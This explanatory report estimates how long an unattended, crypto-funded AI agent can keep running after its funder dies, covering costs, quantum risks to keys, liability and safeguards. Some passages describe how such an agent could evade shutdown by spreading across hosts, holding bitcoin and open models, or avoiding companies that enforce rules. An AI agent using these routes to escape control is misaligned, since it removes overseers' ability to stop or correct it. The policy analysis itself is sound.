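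Fear alone cost bitcoin holders money. Bitcoin fell by more than 10% on December 3, to under $51,000, according to *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026). For a bitcoin-holding agent with a cover of 10 and a g of 0.07, a lasting 10% loss would cut the funded lifetime from 17.2 years to 14.2.

If a signature scheme does start to fail, an owner can protect coins by moving them:

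1. The network adopts a new signature scheme.
2. The owner creates a new key of the new type.
3. The owner signs a payment with the old key, which sends the coins to the new address.

Nobody can do the third step if the old key is lost. The network can't do it for an absent owner either, because once the old scheme has failed, a thief's signature looks the same as the owner's. Coins left under the old scheme are therefore exposed to theft for as long as the network accepts the old signatures. Babbush and colleagues expect thieves to take Bitcoin's dormant coins eventually, unless the network changes its rules.

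An agent that still has its key might also be unable to move its money. Its software may support only the old type of signature, or nobody may have the right to update the program in its secure enclave. A smart contract has the same problem if its rules accept only old signatures and can't be changed. A trustee, a custodian, or an agent with permission to install new wallet software could move the money.

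The danger is greatest for wallets whose public key is visible. A Bitcoin address can hide the key behind a hash until the owner first spends from it, and an Ethereum account reveals its key when it makes its first payment. Solana uses the public key as the address. An agent that pays its own bills will therefore usually have revealed a key. Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) say in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* that more than 34% of all bitcoin had an exposed public key in March 2026.

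The defense can also lock out an unattended agent, as a draft proposal for Bitcoin by Lopp and colleagues shows. About three years after the proposal's adoption, the network would reject payments to the old kinds of address. Two years later, it would let people spend from those addresses only if they passed an additional test of ownership. Lopp and colleagues think most modern wallets could pass such a test, but they know of none that would work for Bitcoin's oldest type of address. If an agent's software predates the test, neither the agent nor a thief could spend its coins.

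This could happen within the lifetime of a well-funded agent even if the December findings prove irrelevant to coins. Lopp and colleagues cite an estimate that quantum computers could threaten today's signatures as early as 2027 to 2030. A fund that lasts 17.2 years from now would run until early 2044.

### Combining these risks with the money

The yearly rate at which something ends the agent, given that it is still running, is its hazard, h. A hazard of 0.1 means about a 9.5% chance of ending in any one year. If the hazard stays constant, the chance that the agent is still running after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over the T years that the money lasts gives the expected life:

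**Expected life = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h**

An agent with a cover of 10 and a g of 0.07 has 17.2 funded years. At a hazard of 0.1, its expected life is only about 8.2 years, and it has an 18% chance of using all its money. Unlimited funds would raise its expected life to 10 years. The table gives the expected life for several cases, including agents that run around the clock (1.14 funded years) and an hour a day (27.4), both at constant prices.

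| Hazard | 1.14 funded years | 17.2 funded years | 27.4 funded years | Unlimited funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Money is the main limit for the agent that runs around the clock, and the hazard hardly matters unless it is very high. The hazard matters more for a cheaper agent. If that agent has 17.2 years of funding and a hazard of 0.1, paying for one more year adds only about two months to its expected life, because it will probably have stopped by then. Halving the hazard adds more than three years.

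Separate hazards add up, but only events that the agent can't recover from should count in full. Suppose its model is retired at a rate of 0.64 a year, its host closes at a rate of 0.33, and lost keys and theft add a guessed 0.02. If the agent can replace neither its model nor its host, the total is 0.99 and its expected life is about a year. If it replaces them successfully nine times out of ten, the total falls to about 0.12, and the agent that runs an hour a day would have an expected life of about eight years. Nobody has measured how often unattended agents manage such a switch, so the success rate is the least certain number in this calculation, and it strongly affects the result.

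Assuming a constant hazard is also a simplification. At the average rate in Ku and Siddiqui's list, about 4 of the 22 models should have disappeared within 3.9 months, but all of them lasted at least that long. The risk of losing a model is fairly low at first and rises as the model ages, so an agent gains time by starting with a recent one. Some other risks also grow with time, because software that nobody updates becomes less compatible with the systems around it each year. Adding hazards together can also count the same event twice, for example when a network's coin collapses and its hosts leave as a result.

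### Who can stop an agent on purpose

The company hosting a program can stop it most directly. In November 2022 the German company Hetzner blocked servers that customers were using to help run the Solana blockchain, because its terms of service prohibited cryptocurrency work. About a thousand of Solana's computers went offline, although their operators had paid. The blockchain continued on machines elsewhere, but an agent running only on one of the blocked servers would have stopped even with money in its wallet.

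A model company can stop an agent by closing the account the agent uses. In January 2024, supporters of the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips paid for a chatbot that imitated him. OpenAI prohibited the use of its models for political campaigning, so it suspended the account of Delphi, the start-up that had built the bot. Delphi then took the bot offline, although the supporters still had money.

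Stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's money without touching its key or server. In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixed people's coins to hide where they came from. Circle then froze about $75,000 of its stablecoin in the contracts' addresses. Babbush and colleagues explain that a few administrator accounts can freeze holders' coins and even replace the coin's code. An agent whose coins were frozen would keep running until its prepaid services ended.

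Exchanges can block coins when someone tries to turn them into ordinary money. Binance, the largest exchange, said in April 2022 that it had recovered $5.8 million from 86 accounts, part of what was stolen from the online game Axie Infinity. An agent that pays its suppliers directly in coins may never use an exchange, but its suppliers probably do, and they may refuse coins they can't sell.

Courts can order any of these companies to act, and sometimes they can reach the money in a smart contract. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered the operators of Oasis, a website for managing coins, to help recover money from a theft the year before. The thief had put coins in smart contracts that the operators could still change with their administrator keys. The operators used those keys to move coins worth more than $100 million to a party the court had authorized.

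If nobody holds an administrator's key to a program, a court has nobody to order to shut it down. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts, because nobody could own or control them. The contracts kept working for anyone who sent them a transaction.

The agent with the online archive depends on a model and a server, so a court or regulator could stop it by having either one shut down. This would probably be quicker than seizing its wallet, but it would leave the coins in place, and anyone who later found the key and the code could start the agent again.

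### Who is liable when the funder is gone

An AI agent can't be a defendant, because no legal system treats it as a person. Qu and colleagues cite a Florida case in which a family sued the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. In 2025 a federal judge allowed product liability claims against the developers to proceed. The ruling shows that a court may look first to the developers, though it did not decide who was at fault.

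Prosecutors have also charged developers whose software runs without them. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on two other charges. Storm could no longer stop the software he had written. Prosecutors may make a similar argument against a developer who releases an agent and gives up control of it.

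People who run software together can be liable without forming a company. US regulators sued Ooki DAO, a group whose members governed a trading program by voting with their coins. A federal judge let the regulators sue the group and, after nobody appeared in court to defend it, ordered it in June 2023 to pay about $644,000 and shut down its website. Strangers who keep an ownerless agent running by adding money to its lease have much less control than Ooki's voters did, but a court might ask whether they knew what the agent was doing.

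Victims can normally bring a claim against a dead person's estate, but executors distribute the estate within a few years, and many US states bar most claims about a year after the death. If an agent first caused harm five years after its funder died, the victim might have nobody to sue except the developer and the companies that sold the agent services. Those companies could reply that they didn't know what the agent was doing. Qu and colleagues add that when agents modify or copy themselves, the behavior that caused the harm may be hard to trace to anything a particular person wrote.

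### Who owns the remaining money

Having the key to a wallet is different from owning the coins in it. An agent can't own property, so if the funder simply gave it a wallet, the coins most likely still belonged to the funder. When the funder dies, the coins pass to the heirs, or generally to the state if there are none. If the funder used a trust or a company, the coins belong to the trustee or the company instead.

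The heirs may own the coins that the agent is spending but have no way to spend them themselves. They could ask a court to order the host to shut the agent down, but the shutdown might destroy the only copy of the key. A stablecoin issuer would be more useful to them, because it can freeze the old coins and may be able to issue replacements.

Many US states also require companies, including custodians and exchanges, to hand over a customer's property to the state if the owner has been out of touch for several years, often three to five. A custodian would have to decide whether an agent's payments count as contact from the owner. If they don't, the state could end up with the agent's money while the agent is still paying its bills.

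Babbush and colleagues say that many countries could treat an outsider who takes the contents of an abandoned wallet as a thief, although no clear precedent exists. They suggest that governments consider a system of "digital salvage", modeled on the law of sunken treasure, in which licensed finders could recover dormant coins and the proceeds would be taxable.

### Proposed safeguards

Qu and colleagues want legal obligations to attach to an agent's money, so that a court could freeze or seize its funds to pay for damage, no matter who set it up. They also discuss giving agents a narrow form of legal personality, like a company's, so that victims could sue them and courts could fine them. In return, the agent would have to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for future claims.

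A bond would work especially well for an agent whose funder has died, because the money would already be set aside. But it would be expensive for an agent with a small endowment. If the agent that runs an hour a day had to post $5,000 of its $10,000, its funded life at constant prices would fall from about 27 years to 14. Insurance might cost less, but insurers would need to know how often such agents cause harm, and there is hardly any data on that.

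Qu and colleagues acknowledge that if agents had legal personality, people could set up a poorly funded one to take the blame for what they wanted done. They propose keeping people liable if they knowingly make the agent possible or profit from it, particularly if they left out required safeguards.

Marino and Juels concentrate on technical limits. They propose research into:

- tests, before release, of whether a model misuses coins and smart contracts or learns to use them without permission;
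- caps on how much money an agent can receive and spend;
- wallets that need a second signature from a person or a more trusted agent;
- transactions that people can reverse, and switches that disable harmful smart contracts;
- monitoring of agents' accounts, with human approval for unusual payments.

Most of these spending controls need a living person, though a cap on spending does not. If the co-signer dies, the agent can't pay for anything, and if nobody answers a request for approval, a payment to a new model company could wait forever. The funder could name an institution instead of a relative, or require a second signature only for large payments.

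A switch could let a named person stop the agent if it became harmful, and it would shorten the agent's expected life very little. Suppose the switch added 0.01 a year to the hazard because the person might use it by mistake. For the agent with 17.2 funded years and a hazard of 0.1, the expected life would fall by about six months, from 8.2 years to 7.7.

The main objection to all these proposals is that an agent could spread across several hosts and countries, so no single company or court could stop it. Qu and colleagues accept this and also doubt that legal threats would deter everyone, since some developers are anonymous or don't care about the consequences. They therefore favor measures that apply to every customer of a service, such as watching for automated server purchases and, in sensitive cases, checking that the customer is human.

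Solana's experience with Hetzner supports the objection, because the network kept going after losing about a thousand computers. Tornado Cash's contracts also outlasted the sanctions. But thousands of people were paid to run Solana's other computers, and an agent, unlike a smart contract, needs its own server and an AI model. Copies on different continents may still depend on the same model company or stablecoin. Each active copy also adds to the bills. Four copies that each cost a dollar an hour would use up $10,000 in about fifteen weeks.

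The proposals are therefore strong against an agent that holds stablecoins and buys inference from a large company, and weaker against one that holds bitcoin and runs an open model on rented machines. Marino and Juels acknowledge that agents could learn to avoid the companies that enforce the rules. They also note that cryptocurrency is easier to stop in practice than in theory, since Ethereum's users once agreed to reverse the effects of a theft. Few funders of an archive agent would have reason to avoid these controls, and a bond or a named person with a stop switch would be easiest to arrange while the funder is still alive.

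## Estimating the years of inference that a given sum buys

A funder can estimate how many years a sum will keep an agent running from what the agent costs today, how fast its prices are changing and how likely it is to stop for other reasons. With $10,000, an agent that rents its own GPU lasts a little over four months, and one that spends a dollar an hour on inference lasts just over a year. An agent that answers a hundred questions a day with a cheap model has enough money for half a century.

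The estimates rest on these inputs:

| Input | Value | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for one H100 | $3.10 an hour | November 21, 2026 |
| Inference for an agent that works around the clock | $1 an hour | April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 per million tokens read, $0.60 per million written | September 10, 2026; same price in mid-October |
| Small server (floor cost) | $120 a year | Typical price in 2026 |
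| Price rise, as a test | 35% a year | H100 rents, January to October 2026 |
| Same-model price | Falls 7% a year | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Price adjusted for capability | Falls 40% a year | January 2025 to July 2026 |
| Price of a score first reached two years earlier | Falls 4.7-fold a year | Three years to 2026 |
| Return on the money | None | Assumption |
| Hazard | 0.10 a year | Assumption |

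### An open model on one rented GPU

Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, a page of daily price benchmarks, listed the rent for an H100 at $3.10 an hour on November 21, or $27,156 a year. If the rent stays constant, $1,000 pays for 13 days, $10,000 for 4.4 months, $100,000 for 3.7 years and $1 million for 37 years.

If rents fall 7% a year, close to the trend in H100 contract prices since 2023, the $100,000 lasts 4.3 years. If they rise 35% a year, it lasts 2.5 years. It would last forever only if rents fell by at least 24% every year.

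The starting price is uncertain. A week after Silicon Data's figure, EconoTimes reported $2.95, at which the money would last 3.9 years instead of 3.7. At October's median advertised rate of $3.53, it would last 3.2 years. Rents may also be about to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in recent weeks.

A long contract would make the money last longer, though a provider might not offer one to so small a customer. Ornn estimates that a five-year H100 rental should cost 59.8% as much per hour as a one-month rental. If the one-month price were $3.10 an hour, five years would cost about $81,000, so $100,000 would cover the contract and leave about $19,000.

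Older or smaller chips make a bigger difference. Silicon Data lists the A100 at $1.64 an hour, so $100,000 would rent one for about seven years. By then the chip would be more than 13 years old, and its owner might well have scrapped it. But demand is still strong. Ornn found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March.

At the low end of the market, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an RTX A5000, a workstation card with 24 gigabytes of memory, for 16 cents an hour on December 3. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it would fit. At that price, $10,000 would pay for 7.1 years of continuous use. But the offer came from a marketplace for other people's spare machines. The same company charged 27 cents an hour for the card in its ordinary service, and at that rate the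 money would last 4.2 years.

Some listed prices are too low to use for long-term planning. The same page showed an AMD MI300X for 50 cents an hour, 79% below its recent median, while Silicon Data's index for that chip was $2.78 in late November. A funder who based a ten-year estimate on the 50-cent price could be wrong by a factor of five.

Few small agents need a GPU all day. Ornn calculates that running gpt-oss-120b on an H100 costs $0.64 per million output tokens at a realistic level of use, which implies nearly five million tokens an hour. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens a day would need the GPU for a few minutes.

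The agent could instead rent the H100 for one hour a day and keep a small server running to start it. The yearly cost would drop to about $1,250, and $10,000 would last eight years instead of 4.4 months. The agent would then depend on finding an available GPU every day, which was difficult for much of 2026.

### An agent that costs a dollar an hour

The dollar-an-hour figure that Qu and colleagues cite is eight months old and applies only to certain configurations. It can be roughly checked against Silicon Data's calculation that customers were paying an average of $0.65 per million tokens on November 21. At that price, a dollar bought about 1.5 million tokens. That is a heavy hourly workload for one agent, and many agents would cost less than a dollar an hour.

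At $8,760 a year with no other costs, $10,000 lasts 1.14 years if prices stay constant, 1.2 years if they fall 7% a year, and 1.7 years if they fall 40% a year. If they fall 4.7-fold or 13-fold a year, the two rates that Roodman and Bye report, the money never runs out under the lifetime formula.

Even a cheap server changes this result. At $120 a year, it adds barely 1% to the first year's bill, but its price doesn't fall. If the price of inference falls 13-fold each year, the agent spends about $3,400 on inference over its lifetime, and the remaining $6,600 pays for 55 years of server time. If the price falls 4.7-fold each year, inference takes about $5,700 and the agent lasts 36 years.

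The effect is even greater near the threshold. Zhu puts the yearly log rate at which prices fall, adjusted for capability, between 0.11 and 0.89. At 0.89 the $10,000 would last forever without the server, but only 3.9 years with it. At 0.11 it would last 1.2 years. An agent with $100,000 could run for more than a century at any rate in that range, provided that prices kept falling and it could keep switching to cheaper models.

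Investing the money in bonds could offset the server's cost. If the $10,000 earned 2.92% after inflation, as ten-year US government bonds did in mid-November, about $9,700 would pay for both the server and the inference forever at a 4.7-fold fall. That leaves only $300 to spare, and somebody would have to hold the bonds and sell some every few weeks at first, when the bills are largest.

All of these long lifetimes require the price to start falling at once. Suppose it stays constant for the first six months and then falls 4.7-fold a year. The agent spends $4,440 in those six months, and the remaining $5,560 runs out less than two years later. It lasts about 2.4 years in total, compared with 36 if the price had started falling immediately. If the price stays constant for a full year, the agent lasts under 14 months. Zhu found no fall in capability-adjusted prices in the first seven months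 of 2026, so a delay of this length is quite possible.

### A light agent on a cheap model

Suppose the archive agent answers a hundred questions a day by email. For each one it reads 10,000 tokens of records and writes 1,000, so it reads a million tokens a day and writes 100,000. It uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists a price of $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. Both prices double at peak hours. If the agent saves its questions for off-peak hours, reading costs 15 cents a day and writing costs 6 cents. That is $77 a year, and the $120 for the server brings the total to $197. At constant prices, $1,000 lasts 5.1 years and $10,000 lasts 51 years.

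The details of how the agent works can change the cost of inference several times over:

| How the agent buys inference | Inference per year | How long $10,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| At peak times | $153 | 37 years |
| Off-peak | $77 | 51 years |
| Off-peak, with 80% of its reading at the price for repeated text | $34 | 65 years |
| An earlier version from another host, with answers within 24 hours | $22 | 71 years |

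*DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price* lists repeated text at $0.003 per million tokens, a fiftieth of the normal off-peak price. The last row uses prices from Doubleword, a company that hosts DeepSeek's open V4 Flash model and gives discounts to customers who can wait.

Even a cheap model's successor can cost more. According to Apidog's *deepseek v4 api pricing*, V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written when it came out in April 2026. At those prices the light agent would have spent $61 a year. By early September DeepSeek had raised the off-peak prices to $0.22 and $0.66, which brought the same work to $104 a year. V4.1 Flash then lowered that to $77. The newer model is better, but an agent that didn't need the improvement now pays 25% more than in April.

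DeepSeek also announced that it would send requests for its larger V4 Pro model to V4.1 Flash, then reversed the decision. An agent that called V4 Pro could have ended up using a different model without choosing to. Such a change might save money, but nobody would be there to check the new model's answers.

### Sums and price paths

The table shows how long each sum lasts if the agent stops only when its money runs out. The price changes apply only to GPU rent or inference. The dollar-an-hour agent and the light agent also pay $120 a year for a server, while the first agent runs its code on its GPU machine.

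| Agent | Sum | Rises 35% a year | Constant | Falls 7% a year | Falls 40% a year | Falls 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own H100 | $1,000 | 13 days | 13 days | 13 days | n/a | n/a |
| Own H100 | $10,000 | 4.2 months | 4.4 months | 4.5 months | n/a | n/a |
| Own H100 | $100,000 | 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 4.3 years | n/a | n/a |
| Own H100 | $1 million | 8.3 years | 37 years | 100+ years | n/a | n/a |
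| Dollar an hour | $1,000 | 40 days | 41 days | 41 days | 42 days | 45 days |
| Dollar an hour | $10,000 | 1.0 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 36 years |
| Dollar an hour | $100,000 | 4.9 years | 11 years | 22 years | 100+ years | 100+ years |
| Dollar an hour | $1 million | 12 years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years |
| Light | $1,000 | 3.8 years | 5.1 years | 5.4 years | 7.1 years | 7.9 years |
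| Light | $10,000 | 12 years | 51 years | 74 years | 82 years | 83 years |
| Light | $100,000 | 20 years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years |
| Light | $1 million | 28 years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years | 100+ years |

The last two columns apply only to agents that can switch models, so the agent with its own GPU has no entries there.

The agent that costs a dollar an hour to run stops after about six weeks under every forecast if it starts with $1,000. With $100,000, it could last anywhere from five years to more than a century, depending on the forecast.

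The light agent would run for only 83 years on $10,000 even if inference were free, because its other costs would use up the money. It would last nearly as long if inference prices fell 40% a year.

The lifetimes of more than ten years in the column for rising prices are unlikely. A price that rose 35% a year for 12 years would be 37 times as high, and customers would have switched to an alternative long before then. That column is more useful for testing the first two or three years.

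### Allowing for other causes of failure

An agent that successfully replaced a withdrawn model or a closed host nine times out of ten would face a hazard of roughly 0.10 a year. This hardly affects the short lifetimes. At constant rents, the agent with its own H100 and $100,000 has 3.7 funded years and an expected life of 3.1 years.

The long lifetimes shrink to less than ten years:

| Agent and sum | Price path | Funded years | Expected life in years | Chance of spending all the money |
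|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar an hour, $100,000 | Constant | 11 | 6.8 | 32% |
| Dollar an hour, $100,000 | Falls 7% a year | 22 | 8.8 | 12% |
| Dollar an hour, $10,000 | Falls 4.7-fold a year | 36 | 9.7 | 3% |
| Own H100, $1 million | Constant | 37 | 9.7 | 3% |
| Light, $10,000 | Constant | 51 | 9.9 | 0.6% |

About $4,500 would pay to run the light agent for 23 years at constant prices and give it an expected life of nine years. Giving it $100,000 instead of $10,000 would add about three weeks to its expected life.

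A funder with $10,000 would therefore do better to spend part of it on reducing the agent's risk of failure, for example by paying someone to check on it and move it to a new model when necessary. If spending $5,000 this way halved the hazard, the light agent's expected life would rise from 9.9 years to 14.4, even though the remaining money would fund only 25 years. It is a guess that $5,000 could buy so large an improvement, but little is lost by trying, because the agent would probably never use that money.

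The hazard of 0.10 is also optimistic for an agent that can't replace what it loses. If the $1 million agent could not move to a new host, and hosts closed as often as Akash's recent decline suggests, its expected life would be about three years, and it would probably stop with more than $900,000 unspent.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the dollar-an-hour agent with $10,000. Without any change, it lasts 1.13 years.

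| Change | Life in years |
|---|---|
| Prices fall 4.7-fold a year from the first day, and the agent can switch models | 36 |
| The agent runs for one hour a day | 21 |
| Prices fall 40% a year, and the agent can switch models | 1.7 |
| Inference costs 80 cents an hour instead of a dollar | 1.4 |
| The agent faces a hazard of 0.64 because it can't replace its model | 0.8 |
| Prices rise 35% a year | 1.0 |
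| The money earns 3% a year | 1.15 |
| The server is free | 1.14 |

The price trend has the largest effect on how long this agent lasts, but it is the input a funder knows least about. The number of hours the agent works matters nearly as much, and the funder can choose it. A funder who wants the agent to last should therefore decide the amount of work first and not rely on a steep fall in prices.

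Other inputs matter more as the bill gets smaller. For the light agent with $10,000, halving the cost of the server extends the funding from 51 years to 73, while halving the cost of inference extends it only to 63. With that much funding, the hazard matters more than either cost. An investment return adds only a week to the life of the dollar-an-hour agent, but a 3% return would let the light agent's $10,000 last forever, because its yearly bill is less than 2% of the fund.

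### Common errors

An agent that can't switch models doesn't benefit from the falling price of a fixed level of capability, and assuming that it does is the most expensive mistake. If the dollar-an-hour agent's code names one commercial model, the same-model price applies and $10,000 lasts 1.2 years. A funder who read that the price of AI falls 4.7-fold a year might expect it to last 36. The same mistake would make $100,000 seem enough to rent an H100 forever.

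Market averages can be similarly misleading. Silicon Data's average token price fell 18% in a week, from $0.79 per million on November 14 to $0.65. The index weights each model by use, so it falls when customers switch to cheaper models. Phillips reports that the businesses using AI most are also slowing their spending the fastest. An agent that keeps using its old model pays no less when other customers switch.

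Another error is to extend a short trend over decades. If prices fell 4.7-fold a year for ten years, they would end up about five million times lower, and a year of inference that costs $8,760 today would cost less than a fifth of a cent. Roodman and Bye themselves leave open whether the trend will continue. The dollar-an-hour agent doesn't need it to continue for long, however. If the price fell 4.7-fold a year and then stopped falling, $10,000 would last:

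- 3.7 years if the fall stopped after one year;
- 10 years if it stopped after two;
- 23 years if it stopped after three;
- 36 years if it never stopped.

Most of the benefit from price cuts comes in the first three years, so whether this agent can get the next few cuts matters more to a funder than the price of AI in 2050.

Leaving out floor costs inflates the estimate most for the cheapest agents. If the light agent's funder counted only inference, $10,000 would seem to last 130 years at constant prices instead of 51. Paying for a domain name, backups or a professional trustee would shorten the 51 years further.
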